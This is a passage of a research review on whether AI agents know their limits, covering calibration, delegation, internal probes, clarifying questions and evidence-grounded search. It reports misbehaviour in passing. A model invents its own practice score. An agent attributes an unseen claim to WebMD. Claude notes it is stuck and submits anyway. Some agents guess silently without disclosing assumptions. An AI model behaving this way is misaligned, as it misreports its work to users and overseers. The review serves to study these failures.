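In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were overconfident about both their own patches and each other's, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Polling several models wouldn't have helped much, because all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks before starting work, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

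### Deciding which tasks to accept

An overconfident agent could still make good decisions if it discounted its estimates of its chances of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested both estimates and decisions. The researchers first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

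In a second experiment, each model played a contractor and received nine job offers in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and whether it accepted. It learned the result of each accepted job before seeing the next offer. Barkan and colleagues picked the jobs so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

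Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut back to accepting about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at recognizing the jobs it could do. It made some money by being more selective and using its existing ability to rank the jobs. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. All the models continued to predict success rates above 50% after repeated failures. Liu and colleagues describe another study in which models struggled to adjust their confidence to their past performance, a limitation the researchers did not see in people.

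Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions made sense given the stated estimates. At each level of profit so far, they looked for the confidence threshold that best separated the accepted jobs from the declined ones, and most decisions fitted it. The threshold also reveals how a model weighs gains against losses. At the threshold p, accepting and declining must be worth the same to the model, so

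p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the profit so far and u(w) is the value the model places on it. Suppose a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 70%, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this way.

If this model estimates a 90% chance of solving a job when its real chance is 50%, it will accept the job. The true expected value is 0.5 − 0.5 × 2.3, or −0.65, so accepting is a bad bet by the model's own standards. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and were poor because those estimates were inflated.

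This can be true even though Moon, among others, found that many models hardly respond when a prompt changes the penalty for errors. Barkan and colleagues never changed the stakes, and they inferred each model's threshold from its choices. A model can apply one threshold consistently and still fail to adjust it when the penalty for errors rises. The models also wrote the estimate before the decision in the same reply, so some may have made the decision fit the number they had just written.

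### Confidence during longer tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 multi-step software tasks with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of success. For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agent learned more about the task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, the estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better after the solution was submitted than after the first call.

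The Sonnet models improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. Their confidence on the tasks they would fail rose more slowly, but it kept rising, and by the later steps they discriminated worse than at the start. (Several recovered when the researchers asked them to reflect on the solution they had submitted.)

Confidence rose during the work in the study by Barkan and colleagues and fell in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate run estimate confidence by reading another run's trajectory, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent in the middle of its own work. The tasks and models also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered. In both studies, average confidence could change a lot without the agent getting better at telling good runs from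 bad ones.

More information did help in *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. The models first predicted near-complete success, then lowered their forecasts as they worked. All eight estimated their success more accurately after the tasks than before, though they generally still overestimated it. One possible reason for the difference is that an embodied agent can often observe whether it has met a requirement, while a coding agent can't see the tests used to check its patch.

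Newer and more capable models are not reliably better at judging their own limits. On the short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but they found no such trend for Llama or GPT. On the multi-step tasks, models that reason at length before acting judged themselves no better than the others did. Liu and colleagues also describe work in which long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at assessing themselves. The coding studies used models released by the end of 2025, and these mixed trends give little basis for predicting how newer models would do.

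### Tests that do not rely on self-report

All these studies asked models for a number. But models have learned from huge amounts of text in which people express confidence or doubt, so a stated percentage may reflect what a person would say about a question that looks this hard. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids the problem by borrowing from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a test they are likely to fail. The main experiment, called the Delegate Game, works as follows:

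1. The model answers several hundred hard questions, and Ackerman records which answers are right.
2. The model sees 50 questions from the same set, with its own unmarked answers and a record of which ones a teammate got right.
3. The model receives new questions and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate. Its goal is to maximize the number the team gets right.
4. Ackerman checks whether the model passed on more of the questions that it had got wrong in the first step.

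A model could do well at this just by passing on questions that look difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for such cues, including the question's topic, its length and human ratings of its difficulty. For some models, the controls also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After this correction, many of the models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the effect was weak. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match between ability and decision, the highest value among 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3.

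That measure is strict, because a model also scores lower for being confident and wrong. Ackerman's second measure replaced correctness with *entropy*, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability evenly across answers. This tests whether a model acts on its own uncertainty, regardless of whether its answer is correct. The best model scored nearly 0.5 on this second measure.

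Asking the models how confident they were gave a worse picture than their decisions in the game did. Their stated confidence followed the surface cues more closely than those decisions did, and in most cases it followed entropy less closely. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions without being asked, and when it did, it made up its score on the 50 practice questions, giving 22% in one reply and 64% in another.

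The models also made poor use of the signal they had. A team could beat both of its members by giving each question to the right one, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always favoured answering the question themselves. Ackerman suspects that this habit came from post-training. Several other models misjudged which questions to delegate. They delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

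Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has already answered, without its earlier answer, and a message that the answer was wrong and it should give a different one. To do so, it has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers for no reason, so in a control version the message is only that the answer was lost in transmission. If a model changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% in the control, it scores (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.375 out of 1. The best models scored about 0.5. On both of the question sets that Ackerman analysed in detail, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that guessing, picking implausible options or adding randomness couldn't explain. These weren't the models that did best at delegating, so predicting one's own answer may be a separate skill from knowing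 whether one can answer.

### Signals inside the model

With open models, researchers can train a probe on the model's internal activity to predict whether it will succeed at a task. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used one reading of this activity per task, taken at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On 444 programming tasks, the probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length alone.

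*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared several ways of predicting an agent's success from its trajectory. It tested three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. In all nine combinations of model and task, a method that read the model's internal activity best separated successes from failures, with AUROCs of 0.70–0.84. The probabilities that the models gave to their own words did much worse, at 0.45–0.70. A method that tracked how those probabilities changed during the run fell between the two, at 0.58–0.80.

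These scores are well above the 0.51–0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues got by asking before or after the work, but the models and tasks were different, and Mammen and colleagues didn't ask their agents to state their confidence. A probe also has the advantage over the model of learning from hundreds of runs that researchers have already marked as successes or failures, so it may learn that certain kinds of task tend to go badly, as an outside observer could. A good probe proves that the information is there to extract, but not that the model uses it as a sign of trouble.

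The signal may also weaken when models reason for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a simple probe of a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model scored only 0.64 when the model reasoned at length. A more flexible probe scored 0.76, recovering some of the loss.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that such signals mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. They asked two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 factual questions. For each wrong answer, they blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change meant that the error came from a strong association with the name. For example, a model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together. A small change meant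 that the model had recalled little about the subject and had produced a plausible answer.

Existing detection methods could distinguish Llama's correct answers from errors it made when it had little to go on, with AUROCs of 0.86–0.93, but the scores were only 0.48–0.69 for errors caused by misleading associations. After training to refuse, the model refused 82% of the questions where it had little to go on, but only 33% of those where an association misled it. Errors caused by misleading associations made up about 29% of Llama's errors on the most popular subjects, and only about 1% on the least popular.

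*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that can lead it to answer when it doesn't know the answer. By default, a group of internal features leads the model to say it can't answer. Features that respond to familiar names suppress that group. This works well when the model knows the fact in question, but it can recognize a name without knowing the fact. In one case, the model recognized a well-known AI researcher and credited him with a paper he didn't write. If agents work the same way, they may be least inclined to search when they know only part of a subject.

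Models may have internal signs of their limits besides familiarity. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that when a model has the relevant knowledge, its internal signs of whether its answer is true mostly depend on information flowing from the question to the answer. When it lacks the knowledge, they depend on patterns in the answer it has written. Some signs of an error might therefore appear only after the model has drafted an answer.

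### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

The best evidence that models act on an internal sense of confidence comes from an experiment that altered it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* averaged the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B over 25 questions where its confidence was high and over 25 where it was low, and used the difference as a "confidence direction". The researchers then shifted the model's activity along this direction while it took 500 new questions, any of which it could decline to answer. The model abstained on 66.5% of them under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

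So the signal was present in this model and affected its behaviour, but it was not very good at picking out errors. As the share of questions the model answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the push changed which questions the model answered but not its answers, it got about 51% of the extra questions right, so the less confident version lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided by declining them.

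*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, complicates the earlier results. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence without being told what would come next. They then saw their answers again and chose whether to show each one to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

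That result alone could happen if stated confidence were a genuine but noisy estimate of being right, and the models used it to make the choice. To test this, Kumaran took the four models that didn't reason at length and removed the part of their stated confidence that their answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Kumaran also trained probes on the activity of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered. The probes predicted its later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but their AUROC for predicting whether its answer was right was only 0.66.

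Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. In the contractor experiment, Barkan and colleagues took the close match between models' estimates and decisions as a sign that models report their confidence reliably. But the two would also match closely if both came from a model's readiness to commit, even if that readiness had little to do with its chance of success.

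Each side of the dispute is right about some errors. When a familiar association misleads a model, the model seems to largely lack the knowledge that it is wrong, at least among the small models that Cheang and colleagues studied, so asking it to be more honest about its doubts wouldn't help. In other cases models have usable information that they don't report, since their decisions in Ackerman's game followed their uncertainty more closely than their stated confidence did. That information is often weak, though, and the better-performing probes needed labelled successes and failures to extract it.

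None of these studies compared stated confidence, a probe and the decision to stop in the same agent on the same tasks. Kaddour and colleagues used models whose internal activity outsiders can't read, so they couldn't use a probe, and Mammen and colleagues never asked their agents how confident they were. If a probe could detect failing runs in which the agent had stated high confidence, a harness could use it to send the agent back to work. If the probe missed those runs too, the harness would need evidence from outside the model, such as a test result.

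## Tests in which the instructions leave something out

Researchers can also test whether agents notice what they don't know by taking a task with complete instructions, deleting a detail the agent needs, and watching what it does. This way, they don't have to ask the agents how confident they are.

Suppose the instructions for a coding task are to write a function that reads dates from a file and returns an empty value for any date it can't read. A researcher then deletes the part about unreadable dates. (*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gap, a parser with no stated fallback value.) The function could now return an empty value, return today's date, skip the line or stop with an error, and nothing in the existing code shows which is wanted. The agent can ask the user, pick one and tell the user, or pick one without saying so. If hidden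 tests check for an empty value, a silent guess will sometimes pass, so researchers need to record whether the agent asked as well as whether its code works.

Some deletions don't stop agents from completing the task. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted deletions by running agents on the shortened tasks. They called a gap *outcome-critical* if every run failed, *divergent* if the results varied, and *benign* if the agents reliably filled it in and succeeded. They discarded deletions that left a different but complete request, such as "find all users" in place of "find all users aged 18 to 34". Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 had outcome-critical gaps and only 15 had benign ones. But the researchers had chosen to delete details that seemed important and hard to guess, so these figures don't show how often gaps matter in ordinary requests.

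### When the missing facts arrive later

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) left details out of the first message and supplied them in later ones. In one problem, the model must work out how long it takes before Jay has 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time. A second language model plays the user and picks the detail that best fits the conversation so far.

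"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 instructions, including coding, database and maths tasks, and ran each version of an instruction ten times. Splitting the instructions across several messages lowered scores by an average of 39%, although the models had all the information by the end. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording involved in splitting the instructions explains little of the drop.

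Most of the drop came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The models could often still solve a problem, but were much less likely to do so every time.

Laban and colleagues blame early guesses. In the coding and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. But the models chose when to answer, so the problems they answered early may be ones they would have got wrong anyway. Their answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from full instructions, possibly because they still contained code based on abandoned assumptions.

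Another of their tests gives better evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. At the end of the split conversation, the user restated every detail in one message and the model tried again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the list of details with no conversation before it. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the final message contained every detail.

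That conversation included the user's messages and the model's own replies. To test the effect of the replies alone, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed recorded conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". The average score of five models rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1. It rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calls to software functions but fell by 0.13 on coding tasks, perhaps because the replaced replies contained useful work.

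On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, removing the model's earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some answers would change on any rerun, but on 40 selected conversations with a small model, Qwen3-14B, removing the replies raised the score by 0.36 more than a plain rerun did. A model's earlier replies can therefore lead it to persist in a wrong guess, but deleting them all also removes good work.

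Newer models still have this problem, but to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that access to documents doesn't remove the drop.

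### Noticing, asking and using the answer

In those conversations the user supplied the missing facts whether or not the model asked. An agent at work on a task usually has to notice the gap, ask a useful question and then act on the answer. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested these three skills separately on 500 real software problems. They had GPT-4o reduce each problem report to a vague summary, and compared three settings:

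- The agent received the full report.
- The agent received the summary and had nobody to ask.
- The agent received the summary and could question a simulated user who had the full report.

In the third setting, the prompt required the agent to ask questions. All six models solved more problems than with the summary alone (up to 74% more), but fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

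The researchers then made questions optional and gave the agents a mixture of full reports and summaries. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the summaries and asked needless questions on 8% of the full reports. A prompt that called questions critical to success lowered these rates to 18% and 3%. With the same prompt, Llama asked questions on 94% of the summaries and 93% of the full reports, so it asked more but got no better at telling which reports had gaps. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the prompts.

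This test counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so it would have marked an agent that read the code first and asked later as missing the gap. But reading first seems to be a good habit. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code and then ask only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions per task as Qwen got from six.

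Choosing the right question is difficult in its own right. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that were missing one fact and asked them to choose the right question from a list. For example, a problem might say that Janet had some eggs and ate one, then ask how many she has now. Asking how many she had at first would settle the answer, but asking how many she ate would be useless because the problem already gives that number. In general, the right question asks for a fact that the model can't already work out and that is enough to determine the answer.

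Leading models of early 2025 chose the right question on more than 80% of the school maths problems, but on only 40–50% of the logic and planning problems. Some of those require working backwards from the answer through a dozen steps to find the missing fact. The models often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve with complete information. In the planning problems, they rarely chose "not sure" when it was an option.

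An agent can also get a useful answer and ignore it. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes learned from the user which files to change and then searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of the problems when it got the file locations and 55% when it didn't.

### Tests of when agents ask for help

Trinh and colleagues put three to five gaps in each of 300 database and software tasks. The gaps were missing values, ambiguous requests and contradictions. Agents could ask a simulated human questions, but the human answered only those about one of the gaps.

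Agents had to discover most of these gaps as they worked. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it could read only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The researchers score questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines *precision* (the share of questions that target a real gap) and *recall* (the share of gaps the agent asks about):

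Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on database tasks and 29.9% on software tasks.

With all the information, Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for the missing details, it solved 39%. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. These drops look worse than the recall figures because the agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be about 36%, close to its 39% success rate on the database tasks.

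Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs and gave little sign of noticing that anything was missing, which looks like a failure of monitoring. Claude sometimes noticed and carried on regardless, which is a failure of control. In 45% of the failures that the classifier attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

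Models released since then do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0%, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 9.7%. The scores aren't labeled, but they appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Reference models without access to the simulated human solved at most 5% of the tasks, so the best new agents must usually be asking about the gaps and using the answers.

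The scores have some limits as evidence of good judgement:

- The prompt told the agents that a knowledgeable human was available and that they should ask when stuck, which many real prompts don't do.
- The percentage of tasks solved doesn't fall when an agent asks needless questions.
- Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers may have trained models on them or on similar tasks.
- The leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 38%, while the commentary on the same page gives it 24%, so the test conditions may have changed.

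Scores were much lower on another benchmark, ClarifyCodeBench. *CONTRA* (2026) measured questions with an F1 score and tested two widely used coding harnesses. Claude Code scored 9.6% and OpenHands scored 10.6%. The paper's own method scored 19.9%. It looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, then filters out unnecessary ones. The underlying models included GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 but not the newest ones on the other leaderboard.

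Agents also overlook some kinds of gaps more than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents established before coding with a checklist of what they needed to know. The agents did best on the purpose and scope of the change. OpenAI's Codex covered only 42% of the points about how the code should be structured and about the same share of the points about what the data meant.

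### Questions that come too late

Even a good question may not help if the agent has already done much of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed details from tasks and supplied them at fixed points in the run, without waiting for the agent to ask. They measured the points as a percentage of the steps the same model needed with full instructions. On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require using several software tools, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was:

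| Missing detail | Full instructions | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (what to produce) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Input (which data to use) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

In the table from Gulati and colleagues, details about the goal and details about inputs both helped about three-quarters less when the agent got them 30% of the way through the run rather than 10%. This doesn't support the sharp contrast they draw, that goal details lose nearly all their value after the first 10% while input details stay useful until about halfway. Learning about the input at 90% was worse than never learning about it, perhaps because the agent had no time left to redo its work.

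By contrast, supplying missing rules and limits helped even late in the run, at least in software repair. The success rate was 0.81 when the agent received them 10% of the way through the run and 0.68 at 90%, compared with 0.56 when it never received them. Many of these comparisons rest on small samples, so the exact cut-off points could easily change.

In a separate experiment, agents could ask a simulated user questions whenever they wanted. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but every task had a missing detail, so a 52% rate alone doesn't show that. The timing is more worrying when the missing detail is the goal, which the agents needed to know almost from the start. Agents need to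 explore enough to find the gaps, but ask before they do much work based on a guess.

### When asking isn't worth it

Questions take up the user's time, and some gaps have an obvious default. Pu and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer questions, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 percentage points compared with not asking. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. The supervisor prompt led to 142 more questions but only 8.9 more points, less than half the gain per question under the executive prompt.

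The software tasks in the same study included many benign gaps. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the tasks without asking questions and no more when it could ask. Asking questions raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, so the gaps were not harmless for every agent.

The burden of asking also depends on how many agents one person supervises. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human's attention. Each can search old records for the missing detail, work on parts of the task that don't depend on it, or queue a question for the human. An agent with more independent work can ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits, but asking sooner adds to the demands on the human.

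An agent can also tell the user what it assumed. Suppose a question costs the user 5 minutes, and an undisclosed wrong guess costs 60 minutes because the user discovers it late. A disclosed assumption takes half a minute to read, and costs another 15 minutes to fix if it is wrong. If the default is right 90% of the time, the expected costs are:

- **Guessing silently:** 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes.
- **Asking:** 5 minutes.
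- **Disclosing the assumption:** 0.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 2 minutes.

Disclosure takes the least time here. If the default is right in only half of cases, disclosure takes 8 minutes and asking is better. Asking first is also better when the agent is about to do something it can't undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studies vague instructions for managing live computer systems, where a wrong guess about which object to change could delete the wrong data, and telling the user afterwards wouldn't restore it.

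The benchmarks differ in how they treat needless questions:

| Study | Effect of a needless question |
|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | No direct penalty, because only the answers count |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Counts as an error if the task was complete |
| Li, Kim and Wang | Counts as a wrong choice, but every problem needs a question |
| Pu and colleagues | Lowers the gain per question, but not the success rate |
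| Trinh and colleagues | Lowers precision and Ask-F1, but not the percentage of tasks solved |
| *CONTRA* | Lowers precision and F1 |
| Gulati and colleagues | No penalty, because they measured only how often and when agents asked |

Disclosing an assumption does not raise any of these scores. In the date-reading task, an agent that returned today's date and told the user so would score the same as one that returned it without telling them, although the user could quickly correct the first agent's choice. A developer who selected models by these scores would have a reason to make the models ask more questions, but no reason to make them disclose their guesses.

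## Search transcripts judged step by step

Grading only final answers doesn't show whether an agent checked its answer or guessed correctly. To find out, researchers read the whole search transcript and compare the agent's claims with the evidence it had seen.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to report what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that, according to WebMD, burnout is a genuine medical condition linked to stress and exhaustion. But it had only reached a list of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement never appeared on its screen. The model had apparently supplied it from memory.

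Nam and colleagues scored agents on 220 web-browsing tasks with three increasingly strict measures. *Task success* requires only an answer that appears to meet the request. *Evidence success* also requires the agent to have seen everything needed to justify an answer, and *grounded success* requires that evidence to support the answer's main claims. Agents scored substantially lower on the stricter measures, especially in tasks that depended on images or on needs the user had only implied. A correct answer from memory fails both stricter measures. This is reasonable because the tasks concern things like current prices and availability, which a model can't know from its training.

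Memory also helps agents on well-known search benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which leading agents mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had and did much worse when they had to go beyond what they knew. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) found mistaken steps even in searches that ended in correct answers.

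*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,350 trajectories from five agents into graphs that trace each part of an answer back to the search that supplied it. Answers were more often wrong when they relied on unverified memory, or when the searches behind them left out some of the question's requirements. A score that combined such signs separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84–0.86. The exceptions included poorly supported answers that were right because the agent's unverified memory happened to be correct, and well-supported answers that were wrong because the agent had researched the wrong target, such as a different person or place with the same name.

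### Whether agents wait for good evidence

The evidence score described earlier (0 for poor, 1 for partial, 2 for good) comes from SeekBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues. Three experts labelled 190 trajectories containing more than 1,800 steps. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then applied the same labels to 28,493 trajectories from six search agents, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One agent was the plain model, one had worked examples in its prompt, and the other four had undergone reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

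| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| With examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher (trained) | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch (trained) | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| ASearcher (trained) | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| Search-R1 (trained) | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

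The trained agents as a group answered without good evidence in 35.3% of trajectories. Search-R1 did so least often, but it was also the most likely to never answer despite having good evidence.

The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they had no supporting evidence. Some of this gap probably comes from the questions, since obscure ones are harder both to research and to answer. An agent that kept searching until it had good evidence might therefore improve by less than the full gap.

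*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher figure from SeekBench: trained agents answered too early in 76.5% of trajectories. Both figures come from the 2025 preprint. The 35.3% is the share of all trajectories that ended in an answer without ever reaching good evidence. The 76.5% comes from an appendix on the timing of answers, which separates trajectories that had reached good evidence from those that had not. It may be the share of trajectories without good evidence that ended in an answer, which would mean that about 46% of all trajectories never reached good evidence (0.353/0.765). The preprint doesn't define the 76.5% precisely, so 35.3% is safer to quote.

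The last column of the table measures how far an agent departs from the ideal of answering when, and only when, its evidence is good. For each trajectory,

calibration error = Σ P(E = k) × |P(answer | E = k) − ideal(k)|,

where the sum runs over the evidence scores k = 0, 1 and 2, and ideal(k) is 1 for good evidence and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent decides five times whether to answer or search again. Its evidence is poor at the first decision, partial at the next two and good at the last two, and it answers at the fifth. The first three decisions were correct, so they add nothing. It answered at one of the two decisions with good evidence, so its error is 2/5 × |1/2 − 1| = 0.2.

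If the agent had answered at the third decision, with partial evidence, its error would be 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.33. But if it had kept searching without finding anything more and answered at the tenth decision, its error would be 9/10 × 1/9 = 0.1. An agent can improve its score by taking longer to reach an equally unsupported answer. This may be why the agents' calibration errors are so similar, although their rates of answering without good evidence range from 23% to 63%. The formula also leaves out the resources each search uses, which the optimal stopping rule would include.

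### What the judge accepted as good evidence

SeekBench's standard for good evidence is weaker than it sounds. The judging model receives the agent's search query and the results, but not the user's original question, and decides whether the results seem to contain what the agent searched for. If the Marlow agent searched for the Leeds firm's register filing and found it, the judge would presumably call that good evidence, although the filing doesn't show which Marlow the user meant. Results that answer only the first step of a longer question could also score 2. This may partly explain why answers based on "good" evidence were right less than a third of the time, and it means the true rate of premature answers could be higher than 35.3%.

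Shao and colleagues also removed ambiguous questions, such as "Who developed the CPU?", and questions that agents could answer without searching. The results therefore leave out many cases where an agent has to notice an ambiguity or decide whether it can answer from memory.

An example from Shao and colleagues shows how difficult it is to judge whether evidence is sufficient. An agent had to name the winner of "the first celebrity big brother on channel 5", a British television show. An early search returned a page about the 2001 series, which the comedian Jack Dee won. The agent wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched further, and answered "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues treat the answer as correct, the page as conclusive and the later searches as unnecessary. But Channel 5 took over the programme only in 2011, and Paddy Doherty won its first series there.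 The agent had good reason to wonder which series the question meant, and the page about the 2001 series didn't support its answer.

The judge also checked whether the results supported each step of an agent's reasoning. The untrained model with examples in its prompt did better than every trained agent, though only 27% of its steps had support. However, the judge had instructions to mark any step that gave a plan but no facts as unsupported. All the agents scored below 0.2 out of 1 on planning steps, and this rule may partly explain the low scores.

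Agents with poor evidence found good evidence fastest when they refined the query or followed a lead. Repeating the query helped very little, as the earlier calculation about empty searches would predict.

### Recording evidence and belief separately

A single score can't describe a question with several requirements, because an agent may have confirmed one, disproved another and forgotten a third. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, collected 215 questions with at least three independent requirements each. For every trajectory, a language model called gpt-oss-120b kept what they call an *Epistemic Ledger*. For each candidate answer and each requirement, the ledger contains two entries:

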